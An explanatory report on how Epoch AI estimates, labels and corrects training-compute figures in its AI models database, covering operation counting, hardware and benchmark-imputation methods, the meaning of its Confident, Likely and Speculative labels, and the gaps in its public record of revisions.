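# Confidence ratings, corrections and revisions in Epoch AI's compute estimates

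## How Epoch AI arrives at a compute figure

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, active since 2021, that tracks and forecasts the development of artificial intelligence. It publishes free databases on AI models and AI hardware. The models database lists machine learning systems from 1950 to the present. For each system, it aims to give the developer, release date, number of parameters (the values a model learns), training hardware and amount of computation used in training. Developers often leave the amount of computation out of their papers, so Epoch AI's staff have to infer it.

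Companion datasets cover the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold, using financial reports, company statements and analysts' figures. It expresses the total in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Other datasets divide the chips by owner or, in *AI Chip Users Documentation*, by the developer using them, which may be renting. *AI data centers* (2026) tracks the construction of large sites using satellite images, permits and public documents. Epoch AI has deprecated an older dataset of GPU clusters, which covered an estimated 10–20% of world cluster capacity in March 2025, and now directs its readers to *AI data centers*.

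### What a record contains

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer used to train a model. Because the numbers are so large, Epoch AI's files use scientific notation, in which 8.1e23 means 8.1 × 10²³.

Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do when rating their products. It gives a 16-bit operation the same weight as a more precise 32-bit one. When a developer builds on an already trained model, the total includes the compute used to train that base model. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an early Epoch AI guide to the method, recommends leaving out the trial runs that researchers make while they settle on a design. It is not obvious what to count when a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI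 has raised the question of whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

Each model has one row in the database, called a record, with more than thirty fields. Most hold a number or a category, but there is also a notes field where Epoch AI's staff write out the evidence and arithmetic behind a value. A record can also include a confidence label, which gives the possible error as a factor of 3, 10 or about 30.

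Many fields are empty. In late November 2026 the documentation from Epoch AI counted 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) had a training compute value and 1,690 (45%) had notes. The inputs to a calculation are patchier still:

| Field | Records with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Type of training hardware | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
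| Utilization, as a share of peak speed | 63 | 2% |

Some records have only a compute value or only a note. In an older published copy of some records, Epoch AI gave Llama 3-8B a value of 7.2e23 FLOP without notes, while GPT-4o had a note beginning "Not known" and no value. Epoch AI describes its coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and quite sparse before 2010. As of June 2026, there were only 215 entries from before 2010.

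### Four routes to a figure

The simplest method is to copy a total that the developer has published. Inflection AI, for example, announced about 1e25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model, and Epoch AI uses that number. The weakness of this method is that developers may define the total differently. Some count a multiply-and-add as one operation, which gives half the total that Epoch AI's convention would give, and a short announcement may not specify which phases of training the total covers. Epoch AI may also check a published total with its own calculation. Meta stated 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, and Epoch AI checks this in its notes using the model's size and training data. The database can therefore list several methods for one value. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the figures, counts a figure as reported by the developer if "Reported" is among the methods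 listed.

Without a published total, the route that Epoch AI prefers is to count the operations. For a dense transformer, the standard design of language model in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the formula is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. Passing a token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP per parameter. If the developer runs through the data more than once, the tokens count again each time. For other designs, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer.

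The formula's accuracy depends on its two inputs, the parameter count and the number of training tokens, and developers of closed models often withhold at least one of them. Zhipu AI said that it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens but gave no parameter count. In its notes, Epoch AI used an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters to estimate 1.2e25 FLOP. If the true size were 100 billion parameters, the estimate would be half as large.

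Compute is also easy to overestimate for models that use a "mixture of experts", where only some of the parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active at a time. The calculation in the notes correctly uses the smaller number, with 10.2 trillion tokens, and gives 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 236 billion would give a result eleven times too high.

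The hardware route works from the machines instead:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

A paper may combine the number of chips and the time they ran into one figure, in chip-hours or chip-days. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format, since a chip handles 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice, after delays from memory and networks.

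Epoch AI illustrates this with Image GPT, an image model that OpenAI trained using the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. OpenAI did not state the number format, so the staff assumed 16-bit, at which a V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second. They also assumed a utilization of 0.3. Multiplying the number of days by the 86,400 seconds in a day, the operations per second and the utilization gives 8.1e21 FLOP.

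Utilization is usually the least certain input because developers rarely report it. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large distributed runs at 30–50%, and its early guide lists examples from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. A wrong choice within the typical range therefore changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. Missing information about the number format can create more uncertainty, as with MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the format and whose estimate is uncertain by a factor of 4.

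Sometimes the chip-hours are also a guess. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from press reports that the French company Mistral had spent less than €20 million on training. It divided €20 million by a rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour, assumed 30% utilization and got 1.1e25 FLOP. This treats a reported upper limit as the actual amount spent and assumes a rental price that Mistral may not have paid. I would call this weaker evidence than Image GPT's chip-days, though Epoch AI uses the same formula for both.

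When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI's last resort is benchmark imputation, which infers training compute from test scores. Epoch AI collects scores for models whose training compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. The staff then find the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question, and use the median across all available benchmarks. This method gave estimates of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

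The method's weak point is its assumption that a developer that did not disclose its compute turned compute into test scores about as efficiently as the developers of the reference models did. Training methods improve every year, so a newer model can look as if it used more compute than it did. Epoch AI limits the reference group to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but its estimates were still off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own test. It did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering. Because the imputed values come from benchmark scores, Epoch AI warns users to exclude them from any study of how compute affects benchmark scores.

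### One record worked both ways

Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, is one of the best documented models in the database, and both main routes are open. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that it trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, using 1,720,320 hours of time on Nvidia A100 chips. (The paper's total of 3.3 million hours covers the whole family of models, so a careless reader could nearly double the answer.)

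Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4e23 FLOP. For the hardware estimate, Epoch AI takes a peak speed of 311.84 trillion operations a second and assumes a utilization of 0.40, which gives 7.7e23 FLOP over 1,720,320 hours. The two results differ by 9%.

Epoch AI recorded about 8.1e23. Its notes don't include a reason for the choice, but the ordinary average and the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) both round to that value. For the later Llama 3-70B, the two methods gave 6.3e24 and 9.8e24, which is 56% higher, and according to the notes Epoch AI took the geometric mean, 7.9e24.

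The 9% gap is somewhat reassuring, since one calculation uses the model's size and data and the other uses chip time. But the 0.40 in the hardware calculation was an assumption. The result would have been 5.8e23 at 0.30 and 9.7e23 at 0.50, so part of the close match is luck. In a fairer test in its early guide, Epoch AI estimated compute for several models both ways and found differences of up to a factor of 1.7.

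The Llama 2-70B record also gives a utilization of 0.4191975017, which someone appears to have calculated from the compute figure rather than measured. Dividing that figure, 8.1e23, by the number of operations the same chip-hours would produce at a full 312 trillion operations a second reproduces all ten digits. The utilization therefore cannot be used to check the compute figure.

The evidence for GPT-4's figure is much weaker. OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training hardware when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Epoch AI estimates the training time and hardware from secondhand reports. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) cites a duration of 90 to 100 days from the database. The resulting estimate is 2.1e25 FLOP, which Epoch AI describes as rough in its notes. The 90% interval, a range that should contain the true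 value nine times in ten, is 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, so the top is more than five times the bottom. A table that omits the interval makes 2.1e25 look as precise as Llama 2-70B's 8.1e23.

Uncertainty in one estimate can carry over to others. Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP if the GPT-4 estimate is right. Epoch AI used 1.0e25 FLOP instead, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 must have needed at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2.

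### Why a published value can change

Epoch AI often adds a model first and works out its compute afterwards, so GPT-4o could go from "Not known" to 3.8e25 without any earlier number being wrong. A change to a value already in the database has one of four causes.

The most straightforward reason to revise an estimate is a new disclosure. Epoch AI estimated 5.2e25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it, and marked the number as preliminary. A statement from Zhipu AI about GLM-4's size would replace the guess of 200 billion parameters.

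Epoch AI can also correct an assumption without new information from the developer. Its early guide suggested a utilization of 0.3 for large language models, while the current documentation allows 0.3 to 0.5. Changing the utilization from 0.3 to 0.4 in an old hardware estimate would raise the estimate by a third.

Arithmetic errors also occur, and the method pages contain one in their treatment of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. The compute such a layer needs depends on filter size. The table in the early guide has the right formula, but the guide's worked example, for an invented network, uses one that ignores filter size. The example's result is 7.9e18 FLOP, roughly 700 times the figure of about 1.1e16 that the table's formulas give. Epoch AI's current documentation has the faulty formula in its table. This would not affect language models, and it does not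 show that any record is wrong, but the formula in the early guide's table is the right one for recalculating an older vision model.

Finally, a definition can change even if the facts about a model don't. If Epoch AI decided to count the larger model that wrote a smaller one's training text, the smaller model's compute value would increase. So far, the clearest examples concern categories. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defined frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released; by late November, the documentation defined them as the top 5. The citation threshold for a "notable" model is 1,000 on the page where Epoch AI introduces the database and 5,000 in its detailed criteria. Counts of frontier or notable models may therefore differ between two copies of the data even if every compute value is identical.

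## Reading the confidence label

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to most model records to show how far off the figures might be. The current definitions are in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation page on inferring missing values. Each label stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value:

| Label | 90% interval | Range for a recorded 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3.3e24 to 3e25 |
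| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 1e24 to 1e26 |
| Speculative | within a factor of about 31 | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 |

Epoch AI writes the bounds in the form "±3x", which means multiplying and dividing the estimate by 3 rather than adding and subtracting. The bounds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, at half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2), one order, and one and a half orders. The top of a Speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

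Most people are likely to see the looser wording in the FAQ on Epoch AI's public data page. It describes Confident records as accurate within a factor of 3, Likely ones within 10 and Speculative ones within 30, but leaves out the 90%. (Both 30 and 31 are rounded from 31.6.) Someone who reads only the FAQ could take the factor of 3 for a guarantee. Under the definition in the documentation, the true value can fall outside the range one time in ten, so a single Confident figure that is off by a factor of 4 does not prove that Epoch AI mislabeled it.

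On its graphs, Epoch AI puts a small question mark on Speculative models to warn readers that the data are not very precise. The question mark does not distinguish Confident models from Likely ones, so a reader has to check the record to see whether a point could be off by a factor of 3 or 10.

### How Epoch AI assigns a label

Epoch AI's staff look at which parts of an estimate are uncertain and by how much. They label the estimate Confident if the developer reported the values directly. They also use this label if they could calculate a value without assumptions, for example because the developer reported the type and number of chips, the training time, the number format and the utilization.

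A record can keep its Confident label even if its estimate relies on an assumption. For instance, a wrong guess at utilization within the typical range changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7 at most, well within the allowed factor of 3.

Epoch AI's example of a Likely record is MedBERT, whose compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of 4. Its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used their chip's tensor cores, which are circuits built for fast matrix arithmetic.

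This is a borderline case, and the label depends partly on which value the staff record. If they record the lowest possible value, the true value could be four times higher. If they record the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, they would be off by a factor of 2 at most. If they also assumed a utilization of 0.4 when the true one was 0.3, the error could reach a factor of 2.7, which would still fit the Confident label.

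Speculative estimates typically rest almost entirely on credible ranges for inputs that the developer never reported. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example, since its staff know the model's training time and hardware only from secondhand reports.

GPT-4's label implies a range of 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, a factor of 31 either side of the recorded 2.1e25. The 90% interval in the notes is much narrower, running from 2.6 times below the recorded value to 2.1 times above it. That width alone would qualify the estimate as Confident, but the staff seem to have gone by the kind of evidence instead. Presumably the narrow interval assumes the secondhand reports are roughly right, while the wide one allows for them being wrong. Readers who trust the reports can use the interval in the notes, but a range closer to the label's is safer for those who don't.

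The range a label implies can also be too wide at the other end of the scale. Llama 2-70B is rated Confident, which allows anything from 2.7e23 to 2.4e24 FLOP, although Epoch AI's two calculations for it differ by only 9%. Confident is the highest rating, so a model with an exact published total gets the same label as one whose estimate could be off by a factor of 2.5.

Benchmark imputation is harder to label. The FAQ lists benchmark scores among the partial evidence behind Speculative figures, but the results of Epoch AI's own test would make these estimates Likely. The staff withheld models one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest, and the 90% interval for the error was a factor of 1.1 to 5.0. The worst published result was for DeepSeek-V2, estimated at 4.6e24 FLOP against a true 1.0e24. I would still not treat a factor of 5 as the limit, because the test covered only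 a few models, all with known compute, and the method is meant for models whose developers disclose much less.

### One label for three values

The confidence label applies to the most uncertain of three fields, which are training compute, parameters and training dataset size. Blank fields don't count.

Epoch AI's *Records*, the documentation page that defines each field, says that compute is typically the most uncertain value. This is to be expected when the staff count operations, because they multiply the parameters by the training tokens and the result inherits the errors of both. If each input has a 90% interval of a factor of 3, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval for compute is a factor of about 4.7, which is enough to turn a Confident record into a Likely one.

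But compute can also be the most certain of the three figures. Suppose a developer announces that it trained a model with 1e25 FLOP and discloses nothing else. The record is Confident while the other two fields are blank. If Epoch AI then enters a parameter count that could be off by a factor of 10, the label should drop to Likely, even though the compute figure is just as reliable as before.

This rule can make the compute value look less certain than it is, but not more certain. If the staff have applied it correctly, a Confident label applies to the compute value, while a Likely or Speculative label may describe one of the other values.

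Many records have a confidence label but no compute value. In late November 2026, 3,535 records had an entry in the confidence field and 1,429 had a training compute value, so at least 2,106 of the confidence entries (60%) cannot be about compute. Anyone who tallies the labels across the whole database to judge Epoch AI's compute estimates will mostly be counting records that have no such estimate.

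A reader can work out which value a label describes by checking which of the three fields have entries and then looking at the estimation method. Our World in Data lists the methods as "Reported", "Operation counting", "Hardware", "Cost" and "Benchmarks". If a Speculative record has "Reported" as its only method, the doubt is probably about the parameters or the dataset. If the notes include the arithmetic, the reader can also try different values for each input and see how much the result changes.

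The label does not apply to any other field, so a Confident record can still have errors in its training power draw or number format. Epoch AI calculates power draw from the number of chips, their rated power, and standard allowances for servers and cooling. It fills in the number format using a language model, which got 4% of 192 test cases wrong.

### How the definition changed

The intervals are newer than the labels. The field was originally named "Epistemic status", and Epoch AI renamed it "Confidence" on October 4, 2023. The definitions in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, depended on how many assumptions the staff had made:

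- Confident meant that the developers or other relevant sources had reported all the inputs, and the staff had not made significant assumptions.
- Likely meant that the staff had assumed some inputs, such as the dataset size or training duration, but had most of the key information and could easily compare the estimate with similar systems.
- Speculative meant that the estimate used multiple assumptions that could be wrong.

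None of these definitions included a number. The guide also had the statuses "Unverified" and "Wrong", for unreviewed entries and known mistakes.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the switch to 90% intervals to June 19, 2024, when the documentation was ready for the database's launch on the "Data on AI" page. Under the new rule, the size of the possible error matters more than the number of assumptions behind it. A hardware estimate with an assumed utilization would probably have been Likely before the switch and is Confident now. A rating can also fall under the new rule. If the staff know everything about a training run except its exact length, which is given only as "months", they need just one assumption, but it could be far off.

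The changelog doesn't show whether staff relabeled existing records. If a label differs between a copy of the dataset from early 2024 and a current one, Epoch AI may have learned something about the model, or it may only have applied the new rule.

Numerical error bounds existed before 2024, but they were tighter and separate from the labels. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the study for which the dataset was created, allowed for an error of a factor of 2. When they calculated the growth rate of training compute, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose that range because it matched the differences they had found when they estimated compute in two ways for a few papers. This is a fairly weak basis for an error bound. Two methods can agree because they share a wrong input, and the comparison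 is only possible for models with enough published detail to use both.

A later chart caption kept the factor of 2 for most models but gave a factor of 5 for recent models with undisclosed details, such as GPT-4. The GPT-4 estimate has hardly been disputed since then. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) put it at 21 septillion operations, the same as the 2.1e25 FLOP in Epoch AI's later list. The stated uncertainty grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 31 while the estimate stayed the same, apparently because the convention became more cautious rather than because the evidence got worse.

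Readers who get the data through other publishers may see another wording. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) mentioned only "some uncertainty". Our World in Data's current page, with data retrieved on November 26, 2026, includes Epoch AI's three intervals and a verbal definition of each label.

These verbal definitions are about the quality of the sources. An estimate is Confident if it uses specific technical details from a reliable source, such as a paper in which a lab discloses that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. It is Likely if the method is similar but the inputs are less reliable, such as details from a leak or an engineer's remarks on a podcast. A Speculative estimate is a best guess, perhaps based on the compute of models with similar capabilities, and "may change substantially" as more information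 comes out.

The two kinds of definition usually lead to the same label, but not always. Under the verbal definitions, a detailed leak about GPT-4's hardware could make its compute estimate Likely, but Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of Speculative. An estimate based on a vague but trustworthy source also counts as Likely under the verbal definitions, but the FAQ says Speculative models have a question mark partly because some developers disclose only "months" of training time or "trillions" of data points.

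The current definition is the one with the intervals. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives the intervals but not the verbal definitions, and the changelog lists no redefinition after June 2024. Our World in Data's page is consistent with this, since it includes the same intervals. The verbal definitions are still useful for describing the evidence usually behind each label.

### Different labels for the largest models

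Epoch AI also publishes a list of models that it believes developers trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, a threshold used in the EU's AI Act. It labels 9 of the 33 models High-precision, 14 Low-precision and 10 Speculative. The page does not define these labels numerically, and they do not correspond exactly to the labels in the database.

"Speculative" is the most confusing label because it appears in both systems. Eight of the ten Speculative models on this list have no compute value, so the label can't describe an interval around one. It concerns whether the model belongs on the list. For example, Epoch AI includes OpenAI's video generator Sora because it performed better than Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta trained with slightly less than 1e25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more computing resources. Claude Opus 4, one of the two Speculative models with a value, is listed at 1.5e26 FLOP. Epoch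 AI considers 5e25 to 2e26 the probable range, which is far narrower than a factor of 31 in each direction.

Low-precision does not mean the same thing as Likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is labeled Low-precision, but its estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP has a stated range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, about a factor of 3 either way, which is the width of a Confident interval. GPT-4 is also Low-precision on this list, although the documentation uses it as an example of a Speculative estimate.

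The High-precision label covers estimates based on evidence of very different quality. Inflection-2 has the label, and its developer published the compute total, but so does Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. GLM-4 is also labeled High-precision, although its parameter count is a guess. The list's short explanation for both GLM-4 and Aramco Metabrain AI is that the staff used parameter count and dataset size, but the Aramco model is labeled Low-precision. Without a published definition, I would use these labels only as a rough ranking and check the database notes for any model that matters.

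The count of 33 is uncertain too. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it believes are below 1e25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. For some, the interval around the estimate includes the threshold, and for others, the staff had too little information to make an estimate.

### Comparing an estimate with a threshold

People often look up a compute figure to find out whether a model is above some threshold. Suppose the recorded estimate is 2e25 FLOP and the threshold is 1e25 FLOP. The chance that the true value is above the threshold depends on the confidence label.

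Calculating that chance requires assuming how the probability is spread inside and outside the interval. A common choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve. Here the curve is centered on the logarithm of the recorded value, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below the recorded one.

In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, so dividing the base-10 logarithm of each label's bound by 1.645 gives the standard deviation. For Confident, the bound is a factor of 3, which has a logarithm of 0.477, so the standard deviation is 0.29. It is 0.61 for Likely and 0.91 for Speculative.

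The threshold is a factor of 2 below the estimate, or 0.301 on the same scale. That is 1.04 standard deviations for a Confident record, 0.50 for a Likely one and 0.33 for a Speculative one. A standard table of the bell curve turns these distances into the probabilities in the second column:

| Label | Chance of being above 1e25 (lognormal) | Same chance (log-uniform) | Estimate needed for a 95% chance |
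|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 85% | 78% | 3e25 |
| Likely | 69% | 64% | 1e26 |
| Speculative | 63% | 59% | 3.1e26 |

Epoch AI's definition gives only the ends of the interval, so the lognormal shape is an assumption. The third column instead uses a log-uniform distribution, which is flat on a logarithmic scale between two limits and zero outside them. Sevilla and colleagues used this shape for their factor of 2. Here it is wide enough for each label's interval to contain 90% of the probability. The chances fall by 4 to 7 percentage points, so the shape matters less than the choice between Confident and Likely.

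The last column depends less on the shape. If the 10% outside the interval is split evenly between the two ends, the true value has a 95% chance of being above the interval's lower end, so the estimate must be high enough for that lower end to reach the threshold. Grok-3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, is the only model on Epoch AI's list whose estimate would be high enough with a Speculative label.

These percentages are a fallback for when only the label is available. For GPT-4, a Speculative label gives a 64% chance that the compute was above 1e25 FLOP, while the interval in the notes gives about 90%, assuming the same lognormal shape. The label can also refer to the parameters or the dataset rather than the compute, in which case the calculation makes the compute look less certain than it is.

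Sometimes the notes show that the error is more likely to be in one direction. The estimate of 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5 is a minimum taken from its predecessor, so the chance that the model is above the threshold is probably higher than the 50% a symmetrical interval would give. The estimate of 1.1e25 for Mistral Large is more likely to be too high, because it comes from an upper limit on the cost.

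If a developer disclosed the true value, the lognormal assumption implies roughly a 10% chance that a Confident estimate would change by more than a factor of 3 in either direction. The chance would be about 43% for a Likely estimate and 60% for a Speculative one. A Speculative figure that triples after a disclosure is therefore consistent with its label, but if Confident figures often did the same, their intervals would be too narrow.

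## Reporting an error and finding the correction

Suppose Epoch AI's staff had counted all the parameters of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 instead of only the active ones. The database would have listed 1.4e25 FLOP instead of 1.3e24, and the model would have appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 1e25. Epoch AI explained in its 2024 database guide how staff should handle a real error.

### From report to fix

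Readers outside Epoch AI can report an error by emailing the data team or the database manager. Employees comment on the cell with the wrong value in the working copy of the database, which is on Airtable, an online database service. The comment should explain the problem and ideally propose a better estimate.

The database manager goes through the open comments from time to time. Whoever handles this one decides which value is right. If the comment is correct, they replace 1.4e25 with 1.3e24, reply and close the comment. If a report doesn't include a replacement value, the staff try to work one out. They change the record's confidence label to "Wrong" only if they can't.

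The staff handle new evidence similarly. They update the value and adjust the confidence label to match. If they doubt the evidence, they reply and leave the comment open, and they can reject the change if the person who proposed it doesn't answer within a week.

Epoch AI also tried to catch errors that nobody had reported. When an outsider submitted a model, a reviewer worked through a checklist before adding it:

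- Fill in any mandatory fields that are empty.
- Compare the model's size and compute with those of similar models and others from the same year.
- Check the confidence label, and verify values more precisely if the label claims more confidence.
- Check that the calculations follow the guidelines.

Reviewers only had to check that no value was "blatantly incorrect", not redo all the work. This check would probably have caught the DeepSeek error, which would have put the model close to GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP. It would be less likely to catch an error of a factor of two. For example, using the whole Llama 2 family's chip-hours for Llama 2-70B would have given 1.5e24 FLOP instead of 7.7e23, and neither number looks odd for a large model from 2023.

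Spot checks could find errors like that. The database manager was supposed to arrange them periodically, and the reviewers were to record their findings. But the guide has no schedule, sample size or error rate, so an outsider can't use it to estimate how many such errors remain.

### The statuses "Wrong" and "Unverified"

In 2024, Unverified meant that the database manager had not yet reviewed a new record, and Wrong meant that someone had noticed a mistake in a record. Epoch AI left records with either status out of its notable-models view. Both statuses go in the same field as Confident, Likely and Speculative, which can hold only one entry per record, so marking a record Wrong erases its previous label.

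This keeps known mistakes out of many people's charts, but a reader who returns to check a figure may find the model missing without explanation. The model may instead be missing because Epoch AI leaves out the smaller members of some model families so that one design doesn't count too heavily in the statistics.

Most corrections probably never involve the Wrong status. Staff use it when they know a value is incorrect but have no replacement, so an error they fix immediately never gets the label. A file with no Wrong records could still contain many corrected values.

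The Wrong and Unverified statuses still exist. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, which covers part of the same database, defines Wrong as an estimate that the staff know is incorrect and have queued for correction. Unverified now means nobody has assessed confidence in the estimate. Another status, Unknown, applies to models with too little information for even a speculative estimate.

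Epoch AI may still be leaving Wrong and Unverified records out of the notable-models file. *Data Dictionary*, an outside project's description of a copy downloaded on May 2, 2026, lists only Confident, Likely, Speculative and Unknown as confidence values. The file may also have had no models rated Wrong or Unverified that day because no notable model had either rating. Users of the full file should search for both ratings before doing any calculations.

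### What the current documentation still covers

Epoch AI now publishes much less about how it handles errors. It still asks readers on its dataset page to email the data team if they spot a mistake, and it lists "auditing accuracy" among the topics of its documentation. But *Database updates*, its page on recurring work, covers only adding models, refreshing citation counts and updating the downloadable files.

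| Step in the 2024 guide | In the 2026 documentation |
|---|---|
| Outsiders report errors by email | Yes |
| Staff discuss errors in Airtable comments | No |
| Reviewers follow a checklist | No |
| The database manager arranges spot checks | No |
| Staff use the statuses Wrong and Unverified | Yes, with revised definitions |
| The notable-models view omits those records | No |
| A script makes monthly backups | No |

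The staff may still do these things. The 2024 guide was written for contributors and reviewers as well as users, so Epoch AI may have moved the internal instructions elsewhere. But a reader in 2026 can't assume that anyone has spot-checked a given record.

### What the changelog contains

The obvious place to look for a corrected value is the public changelog for the models database. As of May 25, 2026, Epoch AI had made three entries in it:

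- **June 19, 2024:** Epoch AI updated the documentation, especially the sections on estimation, and redefined the confidence labels.
- **May 2, 2025:** It reordered the columns in the table view, clarified the criterion for frontier models and updated the formula for training power draw.
- **July 22, 2025:** It expanded the documentation from notable models to all models.

No changelog entry gives a changed compute value or names a model. The entry on the power formula comes closest, because Epoch AI uses that formula to calculate a field in hundreds of records. Epoch AI changed it to account for models trained before modern data centers. The change presumably altered the results for older models, but the changelog doesn't list those models or their previous values.

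The changelog also omits some changes of definition. In early 2024, Epoch AI gave training costs in 2020 dollars and used the developers' own figures where they existed. It now gives costs in 2023 dollars and estimates them from the cost of hardware and energy.

The 2024 guide had its own edit history, with eight entries from July 2023 to February 2024. These also cover changes to documentation, fields and names rather than to individual compute values. Epoch AI does publish old and new values for its chip estimates. For example, it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

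### Looking for a correction in the notes

Because there is no log, the first place to check is the record's notes field. In the 2024 guide, Epoch AI told staff to write down their calculations and where they found each input. For a calculation with more than about five terms, they were supposed to link to a notebook, a web page with code that readers can run. They were not told to keep the previous value or explain why it changed.

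For example, Epoch AI's notes on DNABERT, a model trained on DNA sequences, contain a hardware estimate of 1.4e20 FLOP, which assumes 30% utilization, and an operation count of 8.1e19 FLOP. The recorded value is the geometric mean of the two, 1.1e20. If the staff decided that 40% utilization was more realistic, they would edit the notes and change the value to 1.2e20. A reader who had cited 1.1e20 could see that the new value assumes 40%, but would not learn that the old one assumed 30% unless the editor mentioned it.

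If the arithmetic in the notes doesn't produce the recorded value, someone may have changed one without updating the other. But the value may instead be an average of two calculations, as it is for DNABERT and Llama 2-70B, so that is worth checking first.

### What the "Last modified" date shows

Each record also has a "Last modified" date, which Airtable updates whenever someone creates or changes the record. Epoch AI's current field list omits this column, but the full download still included it in March 2026. Malik (2026), in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a data-cleaning exercise at the University of Calgary, found a date in all 3,237 rows. The field list also omits other columns that Malik found, such as lower and upper bounds for training compute, so it is not a reliable guide to what the file contains.

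The notable-models file did not have the column. Someone who works with that file has to look up each model by name in the full file, which doesn't always work. Malik found only 906 of the 981 notable models there.

The date applies to the whole record, so it doesn't show which field changed, what the old value was or why it changed. Each month Epoch AI automatically updates the citation counts of papers listed in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. Llama 2-70B had 16,911 citations in late November 2026, and that number almost certainly rises every month. If the column still works as it did in 2024, the model's record will always appear to have changed within the last month or so, even if its compute value hasn't. The date also changes when staff tidy up an organization's name or fill in a blank. Each new date replaces the last one, so an unrelated edit in April hides the date of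 a correction made in March.

The date is more useful for ruling out a change. If it is earlier than the day a reader copied a figure, the figure should still be the same. This works best for records without a citation count, which made up about 60% of the database in November 2026.

### Backups and old copies

A reader needs an old copy of the data to see both the old and the new value. In 2024 Epoch AI had a script that saved the main table to its own Google Drive on the first day of each month. If the script is still running, Epoch AI could use these monthly snapshots to reconstruct many of its revisions.

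None of these backups appears to be public. The guide doesn't link to them, and on November 27, 2026, Epoch AI's downloads page offered only four current files, dated November 16 to 24. Epoch AI replaces the contents of these files without changing their web addresses. Its recommended citation includes the access date but no version number, so a later reader can't retrieve the data as it was on that date.

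Outsiders have saved some copies, and comparing them is the most direct way to find revisions. The *API Access* page on DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, offers copies of all four files dated March 19, 2026. It lists about 21,600 rows for the full file, nearly seven times as many as Malik counted that month. DataHub probably counted lines of text, because many notes contain line breaks. Malik found such breaks in 5,538 cells.

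### Whether a log of corrections would be worthwhile

The current practice is defensible. Epoch AI adds models almost every day and often fills in their details later, so a log of every edit would consist mostly of routine additions. Between March and late November 2026, the database grew from 3,237 to 3,731 models. The notes are also more useful than a list of old values to someone who only wants the best current figure, because they contain the reasoning behind that figure.

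This argument is weaker for training compute alone. Over the same eight months, the number of records with a compute value rose from 1,379 to 1,429, a net gain of about six a month. A log of changed compute values would therefore be short unless revisions are much more common than additions. It also wouldn't need to take much staff time, since Epoch AI already generates a log of old and new values automatically for its data center records, *AI data centers updates*.

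The lack of a log most hurts people who cited an earlier value. Suppose a researcher cited the invented figure of 1.4e25 FLOP in a paper and counted DeepSeek-Coder-V2 among the models above the EU threshold. After the fix, anyone checking the paper would find 1.3e24 in the database, with correct arithmetic in the notes, and would probably conclude that the researcher copied the number wrongly. The researcher might not know about the correction and would need an old copy of the file to prove the earlier value.

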